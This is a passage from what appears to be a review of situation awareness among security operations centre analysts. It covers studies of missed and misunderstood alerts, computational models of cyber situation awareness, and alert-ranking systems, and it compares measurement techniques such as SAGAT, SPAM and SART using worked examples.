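The experiments on missed signals used simplified tasks, and most participants were not professional analysts. Moosmann and colleagues tested for failures of comprehension in a working SOC. They gave 12 full-time analysts six cases built from real alarms that their SOC had received a few weeks earlier. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes for all six cases. They decided whether each case was a true or false alarm and wrote down why.

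The 12 participants classified 60 of the 72 cases correctly (83 per cent), but also gave a correct reason in only 22 (31 per cent). All 12 recognised the scheduled security scan as harmless, and eight could explain it, helped by a database that listed the scanning machine's purpose. Eleven dismissed the alerts from software developers' ordinary traffic, but only one gave the right reason. Some said afterwards that the traffic had looked normal.

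The 83 per cent score is limited evidence that analysts understood the cases, because four of the six were false alarms and an analyst who called everything false would have scored 67 per cent. Real queues contain a much larger share of harmless alerts, which makes it even easier to be right for the wrong reason. An analyst who dismisses developer traffic because it looks familiar will probably also dismiss an intruder who imitates it.

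However, the test may underestimate what analysts understand. Analysts had about five minutes per case, and tacit knowledge is hard to write down. The researchers also set a high standard. They rejected the answer that the security software had recognised a file as malicious, which was true but would apply to any alert from that software.

Many participants blamed missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the database. The three best performers checked several fields, compared the two sources and looked for related events. One of the weakest explanations came from someone with more than ten years' experience in IT, and participants' confidence did not predict the quality of their explanations. Analysts' opinions of their own awareness are therefore hard to rely on. In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, 16 of 18 people rated the situation awareness in their SOC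 as high, although most also complained that they could not see the whole network.

Information from outside an organisation causes a similar problem. Kaufhold, Riebe and colleagues (2024), in *'We Do Not Have the Capacity to Monitor All Media'*, interviewed 25 people, mostly from the computer emergency response teams of German states, which warn public bodies about threats and help them respond. Staff checked manufacturers' websites and security notices by hand, which could take two hours a day. The same vulnerability often appeared in several sources and formats, so staff had to spot the duplicates. They also moved between tools that did not share data. Such a team may read every notice and still not know which ones matter to the bodies it serves. The staff's own accounts, gathered to help design a better dashboard, describe this workload well but do not show how often it led to mistakes.

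### How managers and customers add to the load

Analysts and managers see different causes. In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, 78 per cent of managers but only 33 per cent of analysts said that their SOC had too little automation. Half the managers thought that it responded too slowly, compared with 20 per cent of analysts. Analysts were more critical of performance measures, which 50 per cent of them considered inefficient, compared with 10 per cent of managers. The study included only eight analysts and ten managers, so different answers from two or three people would change these gaps considerably.

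The analysts' complaint about measurement still deserves attention, because most of the measures were counts and times, such as tickets handled per analyst or average time to close an incident. By those measures, the analysts who dismissed the developer traffic without knowing its cause would have done well. An analyst who spent another ten minutes finding the cause would have looked slower, even though she could then have written a rule that prevented the next hundred alerts.

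Customers can add to the pressure. Some of the people Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed worked for SOCs that sell monitoring to other organisations. They said analysts there report almost anything suspicious because they fear looking incompetent or being fined. Customers then have to sort through the false alarms.

Biege, Brockhoff and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), have tried to put such influences in order. They started with 457 publications and built a taxonomy from 105 studies of incident response published between 1999 and mid-2024. It covers anything that could help or harm an organisation's ability to respond, such as a confusing performance measure or an analyst's skill. They present it as a basis for forming hypotheses, and it does not establish how much each factor matters. It also contains little about triage, because they left out studies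 that dealt only with detecting or analysing incidents. They excluded all research on military organisations as well.

### Failing to foresee the consequences

Missed signals are the best documented of the three kinds of failure, since several experiments have measured how speed, rarity and time on watch affect them. The evidence on failures of comprehension is more realistic but comes largely from interviews and from one SOC with 12 participants. Failures of projection are the least documented. Participants pressed a key in Sawyer and colleagues' study, chose whether to escalate in Layman and Roden's, and explained what had already happened in Moosmann and colleagues'. None of them had to predict what an intruder would do next or what disconnecting a machine would break.

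People get better at prediction by finding out whether their earlier predictions were right. SOC analysts often do not find out, so there is reason to expect them to predict poorly. Sawyer and colleagues note that defenders pass suspicious cases to other teams and seldom learn how those cases ended. In an outsourced SOC, the customer usually decides what to do and may never report back. An analyst could therefore escalate many cases without learning which were attacks or whether the damage she expected occurred. A SOC could test how well its analysts predict, with little effort, by asking them to write a short prediction when they escalate a case and sending them the outcome when it closes.

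## How has awareness of cyber attacks been modelled?

Analysts who find out how their cases ended can draw on those memories when a similar alert arrives. Some researchers have built computer models of this use of memory to predict when people will recognise an attack. Others have modelled the information that security tools should collect, combine and calculate. Both groups call their subject cyber SA, but their models need different tests. Researchers can check the memory models by observing people, and the information models, which are closer to plans for software, by building the software and running it.

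### Judging an event by remembered ones

Dutt, Ahn and Gonzalez (2013), in *Cyber Situation Awareness*, simulated a defender who judges each new event by recalling a similar one. They used instance-based learning theory, which explains people's decisions in changing situations by their stored experiences. Each stored experience, or instance, describes an event by four attributes: the machine, the directory, whether an intrusion detection system raised an alert, and whether the operation succeeded. Each instance also labels the event as a "threat" or "harmless". The effect of an alert on the simulated defender's judgment therefore depends on the other attributes and on the instances in memory.

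For each new event, the model retrieves the instance with the highest activation and copies its label. The activation A of an instance is the sum of three terms:

A = B + Sim + ε

B rises with how often and how recently the model has retrieved the instance:

B = ln Σ (t − tₖ)^(−d)

Here t is the number of the current event, and the sum runs over the earlier events tₖ at which the model retrieved this instance. The decay rate d is 0.5, so a retrieval four events ago adds half as much to the sum as a retrieval one event ago.

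Sim measures similarity. The model codes each attribute as a number, squares the difference between the new event and the remembered one, and adds up the squares with a minus sign:

Sim = −Σ (new value − remembered value)²

A perfect match gives 0 and anything else gives a negative number. The coding is crude. A web server is 1, a file server 2 and a workstation 3, and this numbering alone makes a web server count as four times as different from a workstation as from a file server.

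The last term, ε, is random noise, which sometimes makes the model recall a less active instance. It equals s × ln((1 − η)/η), where η is a random number between 0 and 1 and s is 0.25.

### Three remembered events

Suppose the tenth event in a sequence is a program that runs successfully on the file server and sets off an alert. The simulated defender has three instances in memory, all from the same directory. The instances are invented, but the settings come from Dutt and colleagues.

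| Remembered event | Label | Retrieved at events | B | Sim | B + Sim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File server, alert, succeeded | Threat | 1 | −1.10 | 0 | −1.10 |
| File server, no alert, succeeded | Harmless | 6, 8 and 9 | 0.79 | −1 | −0.21 |
| Workstation, alert, succeeded | Threat | 5 | −0.80 | −1 | −1.80 |

The model will probably recall the harmless event, even though the first memory matches the new event exactly, because three recent retrievals outweigh the missing alert. An analyst whose memory worked this way could have seen the same attack before and still not think of it, because she had just been dealing with routine jobs.

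The noise leaves some chance of a different result. ACT-R, the general computer model of human thinking that supplies the activation equation, has a standard approximation for the probability of retrieving instance i:

Pᵢ = e^(Aᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(Aⱼ/τ)

The activations here exclude the noise, and τ is s√2, or about 0.35. The three probabilities come to 7, 92 and 1 per cent.

Some other instance-based models blend memories by multiplying the value stored in each instance by its retrieval probability and adding the results. If a threat counts as 1, a harmless event counts as 0, and the threat instances have a combined retrieval probability of 0.08, the blended judgement is 0.08, a faint suspicion. The model of Dutt and colleagues cannot produce intermediate judgements like this because it copies the label of a single instance.

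### What the simulations found

The simulated defender watched 25 events, eight of which were steps in an attack that moved from a web server to a file server and the company's workstations. An impatient attacker carried out these steps in the first eight events, and a patient attacker waited until the last eight. Dutt and colleagues set the share of threats in the defender's memory at either 90 or 10 per cent. They also varied its tolerance for risk, so that it declared an attack after perceiving either one threat or seven. They ran each of the eight combinations 500 times.

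They measured accuracy on individual events with d′, which is Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate), where Z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the defender cannot tell threats from harmless events, and a negative value means it flags harmless events more readily than threats.

| Memory and tolerance | d′, impatient attacker | d′, patient attacker |
|---|---|---|
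| 90% threats, declares after one | 2.71 | −2.63 |
| 90% threats, declares after seven | 2.26 | −2.63 |
| 10% threats, declares after one | 0.33 | −0.35 |
| 10% threats, declares after seven | −0.06 | −0.29 |

The scoring probably explains most of why experience of threats appears to help greatly against an impatient attacker and do great harm against a patient one. Hits and false alarms were counted only until the defender declared an attack. Against an impatient attacker, a suspicious defender had usually seen only threats by then, so it had little chance to raise a false alarm. Against a patient attacker, it usually declared an attack during the 17 harmless events at the start, before it could score a hit. A defender that called every event a threat without looking at it would produce much the same pattern.

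The results for whole sequences have a similar weakness. Defenders with mostly threats in memory declared an attack in 97 per cent of runs, compared with 17 per cent for the others. Every sequence contained an attack, so every declaration counted as correct, and the simulation cannot show how often a suspicious defender would raise a false alarm. Dutt and colleagues write that declaring an attack in a real company would mean halting online operations.

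The defender's tolerance mainly affected when it declared an attack, and only against the impatient attacker. A defender that needed one threat before declaring an attack did so after 51 per cent of the attack's steps on average, and a defender that needed seven did so after 95 per cent. The averages against the patient attacker were 49 and 50 per cent, because false alarms had often ended the run before the attack began.

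Dutt and colleagues recommend training defenders on cases with many threats, but acknowledge that this would not prepare them for patient attackers. The advice has some support from the experiment in which people trained on mostly false alarms later caught fewer threats. The simulation adds little evidence because Dutt and colleagues had not yet compared its predictions with human behaviour, though they planned laboratory studies to do so.

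The model also covers only part of SA. Comprehension means choosing between two labels, and the defender never predicts what the attacker will do next. Gonzalez, Endsley and colleagues describe SA as the product of many abilities, including learning, working memory and projection, and of the team's influence. The model still yields a testable prediction about analysts, that a memory they have recalled recently can outweigh a much older one that is a better match.

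### Combining reports from many sensors

Models of information grew out of data fusion. The best-known fusion model comes from an American military group, the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), and dates from the late 1980s and early 1990s. Later versions have five levels, which the file-server case can illustrate:

| JDL level | What the software does | File-server example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects signals from sensors | Traffic counts and login records |
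| 1 | Groups reports about the same thing into a track | One track for the transfer, its destination and the account |
| 2 | Relates tracks to one another | The same account has logged in to two workstations |
| 3 | Estimates present and future impact | The whole database will be gone by 4:13 |
| 4 | Adjusts the sensors and the process | Record more traffic from the two workstations |

In 2010, George Tadda and John Salerno of the US Air Force Research Laboratory combined this model with Endsley's. They grouped levels 0 and 1 into a process that identifies objects and activities, and levels 2 and 3 into one that assesses the situation. This gave designers a reason to build software that relates events and estimates their consequences as well as detecting them. But it also made it easy to treat a level 3 calculation as an analyst's projection. Tadda, Salerno and their colleagues developed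 measures of how well a system detects attacks, groups alerts and assesses impact.

Barford and colleagues divide cyber SA into seven aspects, grouped into three phases. Recognition includes awareness of the current situation, the quality of the information about it, and its plausible futures. Comprehension includes the attack's impact, the attacker's behaviour and the cause of the situation. Projection includes only how the situation evolves. Putting plausible futures under recognition is odd, since working them out is what Endsley means by projection. *A Survey on Threat Situation Awareness Systems* (Alavizadeh, Jang-Jaccard and colleagues, 2021) uses the same three phases but puts the question of what may happen in future under projection.

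The most useful item on the list is probably the quality of the information, which Endsley's three levels do not treat separately. Barford and colleagues judge it by truthfulness, completeness and freshness. The analyst in the file-server case might know that the schedule lists no backup, but that is of little use if nobody has updated it since spring. A tool could help by showing the date of the last update next to the schedule.

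In this account, as in Endsley's, cyber SA does not include planning or choosing a response. The chapter describes awareness as belonging to a whole system, which is similar to the idea of distributed SA in research on teams.

### Predicting the attacker's next step

An attack graph is a map of the ways an intruder could move through a network. Each point stands for something the intruder has gained, such as control of a machine, and each arrow stands for a step from one gain to the next. Software builds the graph from records of the machines, their known flaws and the connections that firewalls allow. The software can then list the routes from a compromised machine to a valuable one.

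Barford and colleagues warn that these tools treat their inputs as certain, so their estimates can be very misleading during an attack. Suppose an intruder on the file server could reach the payroll server by two routes. According to the records, staff have patched the flaw used in the first route, and a firewall blocks the second. A tool that treats both records as certain finds no open route. But if the patch record has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and the firewall record a 20 per cent chance, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one route is open is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 per cent.

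In the same chapter, Tadda argues that people will trust an automated decision only if the process behind it is deterministic. Such a process can still meet the call to handle uncertainty, because a fixed calculation can produce a probability. The analyst could check the 28 per cent by hand and would probably want to know which record is less reliable.

An intruder may have an open route to payroll but no interest in it. According to Barford and colleagues, a defender has to understand the attacker's intent, opportunity and capability, as well as the network's own weaknesses, to narrow the possible futures to plausible ones. Calspan-UB Research Center's *National Center for Multisource Information Fusion* (2009) describes FuSIA, a program that makes projections from capability, opportunity, behaviour and intent. In the file-server case, capability would cover the intruder's break-in tools,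 and opportunity would cover the machines within reach. Intent is probably the hardest to establish, because sensors record only what the intruder does.

Alavizadeh and colleagues summarise a survey in which Martin Husák and others sorted methods of predicting attacks into three groups. Discrete models, such as attack graphs and Markov models, represent an attack as a series of separate states. A Markov model gives each possible next state a probability that depends on the current state. Continuous models, such as time series, track quantities that rise and fall, and could predict the number of attacks next week. The third group uses machine learning and data mining to find patterns in past attacks.

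Forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they extend. If a model predicts each step correctly 80 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get three steps in a row right only about half the time. Good training examples are also scarce, because most organisations have few recorded attacks.

### What displays leave out

The calculations help an analyst only if she receives them in a usable form. Jiang and colleagues found that most displays in the 54 papers they reviewed support only perception. Most show information about threats, but few show the impact of an attack, plans for responding to it or information shared within a team.

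This probably explains part of the shortage at the higher levels. A map of suspicious connections can help an analyst notice the transfer from the file server, but she also needs to know which services depend on the machine to decide whether to disconnect it. Most of the displays were for operational staff. Few were for managers or people without security training, although a manager may have to approve the disconnection. Jiang and colleagues worked from published descriptions, so the levels they assigned indicate what a display could support.

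### A test of the three levels in software

Karunasingha, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Perception, Comprehension, and Projection for Alert Validation*, compared the levels of situation awareness inside a single system that ranks alerts. They used two sets of recordings, Cadets and Theia, from a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. In one Cadets attack, the intruder broke in through a web server program, connected the machine to a remote computer and downloaded malicious software. The intruder then tried to insert code into the program that handles remote logins, which made the machine unstable and cut its connection.

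An alert represents perception. The detector Captain tags programs, files and connections by trustworthiness and confidentiality, passes the tags along as data flows between them, and raises an alert when the tags meet a suspicious condition.

Comprehension is modelled as a set of causal graphs. An adapted version of the program Kairos reconstructs the activity that led to the alert, showing which programs started other programs, read files or opened connections. It then splits the result into smaller graphs, each a possible account of what happened.

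For projection, Karunasingha and colleagues extended the graphs with activity recorded in the 10 to 100 minutes after the alert. They used recorded activity instead of forecasts to avoid forecasting errors, and acknowledge that this does not show whether anyone could have predicted the activity when the alert appeared.

A classifier estimated how likely each alert was to belong to an attack. It learned to compress and rebuild a numerical summary of each graph, and gave a higher probability to graphs that it rebuilt badly, because these were unlike most of the training data. It then combined the probabilities:

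P(attack) = 1 − Π (1 − pⱼ)^(wⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the probability for graph j and wⱼ is its weight. One suspicious graph is enough to raise the score. With weights of 1, three graphs with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 give a score of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.71. The classifier adjusted this score using the alert's own features. It was trained with confirmed attack alerts as positive and all others as unlabelled, because nobody had verified that the others were harmless.

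Karunasingha and colleagues trained the classifier on recordings from some days and tested it on those from another day. They compared it with two simpler rankings based on Kairos's anomaly scores. The test days contained only seven attack alerts for Cadets and, judging by the published percentages, four for Theia.

| Ranking method | Cadets: attack alerts in top 5, 10, 20 | Cadets: mean rank | Theia: attack alerts in top 5, 10, 20 | Theia: mean rank |
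|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly score of the surrounding activity | 2, 2, 4 | 17.6 | 0, 0, 0 | 166.8 |
| Score of the most anomalous graph | 1, 2, 4 | 18.0 | 0, 1, 1 | 95.0 |
| Classifier, activity up to the alert | 3, 4, 5 | 13.6 | 3, 3, 3 | 22.0 |
| Classifier, with later activity | 3, 5, 5 | 12.6 | 2, 2, 4 | 8.5 |

The last row adds 60 minutes of later activity for Cadets and 40 for Theia, based on how long the attacks lasted. A lower mean rank is better because analysts reach the attack alerts sooner.

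Karunasingha and colleagues report that the classifier, using only activity up to the alert, lowered the mean rank by up to 24.6 per cent on Cadets and 86.8 per cent on Theia. These reductions are relative to the weaker of the two simple rankings in each case, and they fall to 23 and 77 per cent against the stronger one. The share of attack alerts in the top five rose by up to 28.6 and 75 percentage points, or two more alerts on Cadets and three on Theia.

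Karunasingha and colleagues conclude that comprehension helps analysts check alerts, but their comparison does not isolate comprehension's effect. Both simple rankings already used the causal graphs, so the gain shows the value of training a classifier on those graphs. Captain does not rank its alerts, so there was no perception-only ranking to compare against. Training the same classifier only on the alerts' own features could have provided one.

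The Theia test was also easier than real work. Captain had raised many false alerts outside the documented attack period, and Karunasingha and colleagues left these out to save computing time. A SOC cannot do this because it does not know when an attack will take place.

### Why more information did not always help

Adding later activity made little difference on Cadets, where the mean rank improved by one place. The mean rank improved much more on Theia, but mostly because of one alert. Before the addition, three of the four attack alerts were in the top five, so a mean rank of 22 puts the fourth at around 80th. Afterwards, all four were in the top 20, but at least one alert from the top five had dropped below tenth place. An analyst with time for 20 alerts would have found all four attack alerts instead of three, but an analyst with time for only five would have found one fewer than before.

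Including a longer period after each alert did not steadily improve the results on either dataset. On Cadets, alerts that already ranked high stayed fairly stable as the period changed, while lower-ranked ones moved up at some settings and down at others. The simple rankings often got worse. On Cadets, the mean rank by surrounding activity went from 17.6 to 36.1 when the later hour was included. Much of a computer's activity after an alert is unrelated to it, so a longer recording can add more noise than evidence. With so few attack alerts, though, it is hard to tell a real pattern from changes in the rank of one or two.

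Waiting also allows harm that a ranking test doesn't measure. In the file-server case, 40 more minutes of observation would let the intruder copy another 120 gigabytes. Karunasingha and colleagues suggest that future systems should decide for each alert whether more evidence is worth collecting, and stop once there is enough. This is sensible, but the decision would have to weigh the possible damage as well as how uncertain the alert is.

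No analysts took part in the study. The classifier used a summary of each graph that consisted mainly of counts, such as the number of files and network connections, along with anomaly scores and the time covered, so it did not trace causes and effects as a person might. A better ranking could bring an analyst to a real attack sooner, but she would still have to understand the attack. The graphs might help her understand it, or they might take time she needs for the next alert. To find out, researchers would have to give analysts the same alerts with and without the graphs, then ask them what had happened and what the intruder would do next.

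## How can a person's awareness be measured during a cyber incident?

Researchers can measure an analyst's awareness by asking her what has happened and what the intruder will do next, either while a simulation is paused or while she works. They have to decide what counts as a right answer. They can also have her rate her own awareness, have an expert watch her, or infer what she knows from what she does. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens et al., 2026) combined 14 earlier reviews, which covered at least 477 studies in medicine, aviation, driving and other fields, and identified 38 tools. Most had little evidence behind them. SAGAT, which pauses the simulation to ask questions, had the most evidence, and the paper recommends it as the best current practice.

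### Stopping the simulation

Endsley introduced SAGAT, the situation awareness global assessment technique, for aviation in 1988. The researcher writes questions based on a goal-directed task analysis. The participant works in a simulator until it freezes at a moment she cannot predict. Her screens go blank, she answers questions on all three levels of situation awareness, and the simulation continues from where it stopped. Afterwards the researcher compares each answer with the state of the simulation at the freeze.

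The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) pauses a simulated incident at unpredictable times and blanks the screens before questioning the analyst, so that she can't prepare for the questions or look up the answers. It needs a simulator because nobody can pause a real attack, and each new scenario needs its own questions.

Blanking the screens also makes the analyst rely on memory, which *Evaluation of Cyber Situation Awareness* (Nikolov, Perez and Mees, 2024) lists among the method's main disadvantages. An analyst may know which log shows when a phishing email arrived without remembering the time, yet the paper's sample questions for perception include times of this kind. A question about a detail that no analyst would memorise is a bad question, even though the method as a whole does not seem to be a memory test. Endsley's review of SAGAT studies found no relation between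 people's scores and their working memory.

Measuring awareness in security is also difficult because an analyst may not know that an attack has begun, and the measurement can reveal it. Evangelopoulou and Johnson, in *Empirical Framework for Situation Awareness Measurement Techniques in Network Defense*, decided against SAGAT because a freeze could alert participants to an attack. Researchers can reduce this problem by also freezing sessions in which nothing is wrong, and by asking questions that make sense whether or not there is an attack. For example, "Is any account behaving unusually?" reveals less than "Which account has the intruder stolen?"

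### Asking while the analyst works

In the situation present assessment method (SPAM), the simulation keeps running and the screens stay on while the participant answers questions. She hears or sees that a question is ready, accepts it when she can, and answers. The researcher records whether she is right and how long she took. Someone who already knows the answer, or knows where to find it, should respond faster than someone who has to search.

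This suits security work in one respect, because analysts constantly look things up and aren't expected to recite logs from memory. But it makes the score harder to interpret, since a fast answer may come from a good understanding of the incident or from skill with the search tool. The participant can also put off a question until she is less busy. Endsley argues that this biases the results, because the researcher learns least about the moments when she is most likely to lose track.

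Endsley compared the two methods in a 2021 review, which Moens and colleagues summarise:

| | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that detected an expected difference in awareness | 85.5% | 64% |
| Studies that found harm to performance or workload | 0 of 11 | 6 of 15 |

The first row shows what Endsley calls sensitivity. Each study compared conditions that should have produced different levels of awareness, such as two displays or two levels of automation, and the measure succeeded if it detected the difference. The SAGAT figure comes from 152 studies and rises to 94 per cent among the 64 that used the method as intended, with real freezes, separate results for each level or question, and enough participants.

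A study can fail this test even if the measure works, because the new display may not have improved anyone's awareness. Studies that find no difference are also less likely to be published, which would raise both percentages. The gap between the methods is harder to dismiss, although Endsley invented one of them and the two sets of studies covered different tasks.

The second row is surprising, since a freeze looks like the greater interruption. This may be because the task stops during a freeze, whereas participants must answer SPAM questions while the task continues. However, eleven studies are too few to show that freezes are harmless. Even if 28 per cent of all such studies would find harm, it would not be extraordinary for 11 to find none. Other reviews that Moens and colleagues cover describe SAGAT as intrusive, partly because they count any disruption of the work as intrusion, whether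 or not performance suffers.

Asking questions without pausing the exercise has a clear advantage for security research because the questions can be hidden in the scenario. People already call a SOC during incidents, so an actor playing the company's lawyer could phone to ask how much customer data has been lost, without the analyst realizing that the call is a test.

### Scoring one analyst

The file-server theft can serve as an invented example of a simulated intrusion. At 2:00, an attack program starts copying the 400-gigabyte customer database at 50 megabytes a second, and at 2:30 it doubles the speed. It also uses the stolen account to try two workstations, failing on A and later succeeding on B. A colleague hands the case to the analyst as a suspected theft, so the questions do not reveal that there is an intruder.

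The researchers freeze the session at 2:20 and 2:40 and ask the same six questions each time. They give one mark for a right answer and none for a wrong one.

| Level | Question | True answer at 2:20 | True answer at 2:40 | Her marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | How fast is the file server sending data out? | 50 MB a second | 100 MB a second | 1, 1 |
| Perception | Which workstations has the stolen account tried? | A | A and B | 1, 1 |
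| Comprehension | How much of the database has left the network? | 15% | 38% | 1, 0 |
| Comprehension | Which machines does the intruder control? | The file server | The file server and B | 1, 1 |
| Projection | When will the copy be complete at the present speed? | 4:13 | 3:22 | 1, 0 |
| Projection | What will the intruder try next? | Log in to B | Reach the payroll server from B | 0, 1 |

The researchers get the true answers from several sources. Network counters give the copying speed, and login records show which workstations the account has tried. The attack program logs which attempts succeeded, so the researchers know what the intruder controls even if the analyst's tools do not show it. They calculate the amount copied and the finishing time from the speeds. By 2:40, for example, the intruder has copied 90 gigabytes at the old speed and 60 at the new one, for a total of 150, and the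 remaining 250 will take about 42 minutes. The attack program's script shows what the intruder will do next. Before the session, the researchers also decide how close an answer must be to count as correct, such as within five percentage points for the share of the database copied and ten minutes for the finishing time.

The analyst scores 9 out of 12, with 4 out of 4 for perception, 3 for comprehension and 2 for projection. Her mistakes are more informative than the total. At 2:40 she gave the new speed correctly, but said that 30 per cent of the database had been copied and that the copy would finish at 4:13. Both answers would have been right if the speed had not changed. She had noticed the change but had not yet worked out its consequences, so she believed she had 51 minutes more than she did.

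Her other mistake perhaps shouldn't count as one. At 2:20 she expected the intruder to go straight for the payroll server. That was a reasonable guess on the evidence she had, but in the script the intruder happened to try workstation B first. Scoring such questions against the script rewards people for guessing what the scenario's designer had in mind. A fairer answer key would come from several experienced analysts who see only the evidence available at the freeze and list the moves they consider likely.

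Projection questions are also difficult to write because they can end up testing decisions about the response, which Endsley's definition keeps separate from awareness. Evangelopoulou and Johnson's examples include how to stop the attack and whether to report it, and Nikolov and colleagues include what to write in the incident documentation. An analyst could correctly predict the intruder's next move without knowing her company's reporting rules.

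### How much nine out of twelve can tell

Twelve answers are a small sample of everything the researchers might have asked. Let p be the share of similar questions that the analyst would answer correctly in the long run. An exact 95 per cent interval for p runs between two limits. At the lower limit, a score of nine or more would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time:

Σ (k from 9 to 12) C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.43

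At the upper limit, a score of nine or fewer would be equally rare:

Σ (k from 0 to 9) C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.95

Here C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 12. The analyst's score of 75 per cent is therefore compatible with a true score of about 43 to 95 per cent. A colleague who got 7 out of 12 would have an interval of 28 to 85 per cent, so it would be unfair to call him less aware on this evidence.

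The scores for each level are weaker still, because each rests on four answers:

| Level | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 4 of 4 | 40% to 100% |
| Comprehension | 3 of 4 | 19% to 99% |
| Projection | 2 of 4 | 7% to 93% |

The intervals overlap almost completely, so they don't justify sending her on a course about predicting attackers' behaviour. If anything, they are too narrow, because the formula assumes that each answer is independent, and two of her three mistakes had the same cause.

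Estimating one analyst's score of 75 per cent to within about ten percentage points would take about 72 answers, or twelve freezes of six questions, which is too many interruptions for any incident simulation. SAGAT is better suited to comparing groups. If 20 analysts used one display and 20 used another, and each answered 12 questions, researchers would have 240 answers per display and could estimate the difference to within about eight points. That margin is the best case, because analysts differ from one another as well as from question to question.

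### Asking people to rate themselves

The situation awareness rating technique, or SART, avoids most of this preparation. After the session, the participant rates statements on a seven-point scale, and the researcher combines the ratings into three parts: how well she understood the situation (U), how much it demanded of her attention (D), and how much attention she had to give (S). The usual score is:

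SART = U − (D − S)

SART partly measures how busy an analyst was, because its formula treats spare attention as part of awareness. Suppose an analyst rates her understanding of an incident at 5, the demand on her attention at 6 and her supply of attention at 4. Her score is 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. If she gives the same ratings for understanding and supply after a quieter incident, but rates demand at only 3, her score doubles to 6.

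An analyst's self-rating on SART also reflects how confident she was. If she doesn't know that she missed a second compromised machine, she cannot lower her rating to account for it. Moens and colleagues report that most studies found no significant correlation between SART and tests with right and wrong answers. One study used QUASA, which asks people whether statements about the situation are true and how confident they are in their answers. SART scores rose with confidence but fell as accuracy increased. People may also adjust their ratings to fit how the session ended, so a lucky success can look like good awareness.

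The little evidence from network defence is similar. Evangelopoulou and Johnson describe a small study in which participants rated their own expertise in network monitoring and then matched videos and images to types of attack. Those who called themselves experts made more mistakes than the other groups. Moosmann and colleagues found that analysts' confidence did not predict how well they explained an alert.

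*Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) suggests that self-ratings may still be enough when testers only want to check that a new military system has not made awareness worse, but that a system designed to improve awareness needs an objective test. It is also useful to measure people's confidence along with their accuracy. The analyst who thought the copy would finish at 4:13 is in more danger if she is certain, because she has no reason to check again. A researcher could measure confidence by adding "How sure are you?" to each SAGAT question.

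### Watching the analyst

An expert observer can rate awareness without interrupting anyone. The best-known scale, SABARS, comes from the US Army and lists behaviours that help a person gain awareness, such as asking for missing information. Nikolov and colleagues note that ratings of this kind can distinguish experienced platoon leaders from inexperienced ones. Moens and colleagues cite a study of 14 people in infantry roles in which SABARS ratings correlated with SAGAT scores.

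Infantry leaders give orders and move about, but much of an analyst's work is silent reading, so an observer may watch her look at a login record for ten seconds without knowing whether she understood it. Asking her to think aloud would help, but might also change how she works. The reviews of medical rating scales suggest that awareness is generally hard to observe, since observers tended to agree less about it than about other skills.

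Nikolov and colleagues point out that the observer also has to know the scenario well, which creates a risk of hindsight bias. An observer who knows that workstation B has been compromised may rate the analyst as slow to notice, even though the evidence reached her screen only a minute ago. Recording what each participant could have seen, and when, would be a simple precaution.

### Inferring awareness from actions and results

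Computers record nearly everything an analyst does at work, so her actions are easy to measure. Eye trackers can also record where she looked. A researcher can introduce a change in the simulation, such as a new login on workstation B, and time how long she takes to react.

Eye tracking and planted changes both require a guess about what the analyst was thinking. A glance at the right number does not show that she understood it, and Moens and colleagues report that eye tracking captures only perception. The evidence is mixed even for perception. In one review, four of the ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant of it found a significant correlation. A planted change can make an analyst seem less aware than she is, because one who sees a new login and decides to watch it quietly looks the same as one who missed it.

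Results are a less direct measure of awareness. Green and colleagues warn against assuming that a person who performs well has good awareness, because awareness makes a good decision more likely but does not guarantee one. The analysts who dismissed the software developers' alerts without knowing their cause are an example.

Security operations centers judge analysts mostly by how many cases they handle and how long they take. *A systematic method for measuring the performance of a cyber security operations centre analyst* (Agyepong, Cherdantseva and colleagues, 2023) points out that analysts can raise their count by choosing easy cases. Analysts may also have to wait for evidence from another company, which lengthens their times through no fault of their own.

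Agyepong and colleagues therefore left out average response times when they designed a new score with a panel of industry experts. The score weights the parts of an analyst's job and includes guidance for judging the quality of investigations and written reports. They tried it in two SOCs. It measures performance more fairly than a count of tickets, and a good report may reveal some of what the analyst understood. But she writes the report after the incident, when she has had time to find out what she did not know at 2:40.

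### Instruments built for cyber defence

Ofte and Katsikas concluded in *Understanding Situation Awareness in SOCs* that research on SOCs seems to rely too much on indirect measures. They found a few exceptions, mainly in studies of new tools, that used specialised and precise measurements. Indirect measures are common partly because researchers developing ways to measure awareness have worked extensively on realistic settings and proposed procedures, but have published relatively few scores from analysts.

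In *CyberCog*, Rajivan (2011) built one of the early settings for this research, a synthetic task environment that recreates the important difficulties of a job in a form researchers can control. Participants sort through network events using a map of the network, records of its users, a list of known weaknesses and a mock website about current attacks. They can share events with teammates and plan a response. Rajivan refined the system over three versions with advice from security experts. He then ran a pilot with three participants to check that people without a security background could do the task and that the software collected usable data. The pilot tested CyberCog itself, and three participants were too few to show much about analysts' awareness.

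CyberCog records performance and interactions, so a researcher who used only its logs would still be inferring awareness from behaviour. Its more lasting contribution is that researchers know which attacks are in the simulation, so they could score the answers to a SAGAT test. Rajivan points out that nobody can be sure which attacks are under way in a real SOC, and that researchers there cannot vary one factor at a time, as they can in a simulation.

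Cyber defence exercises, in which teams protect a practice network, are more realistic. Researchers have proposed adding awareness tests to them, partly to find out whether a new security product helps the people who use it. Rajivan thought researchers had too little control over exercises, and too little knowledge of what was actually happening in them, for this purpose, although exercises could help them learn what analysts need to know. A scripted attack leaves an exact record, but a live attacker improvises and would have to log every step and, for projection questions, write down the next one in advance.

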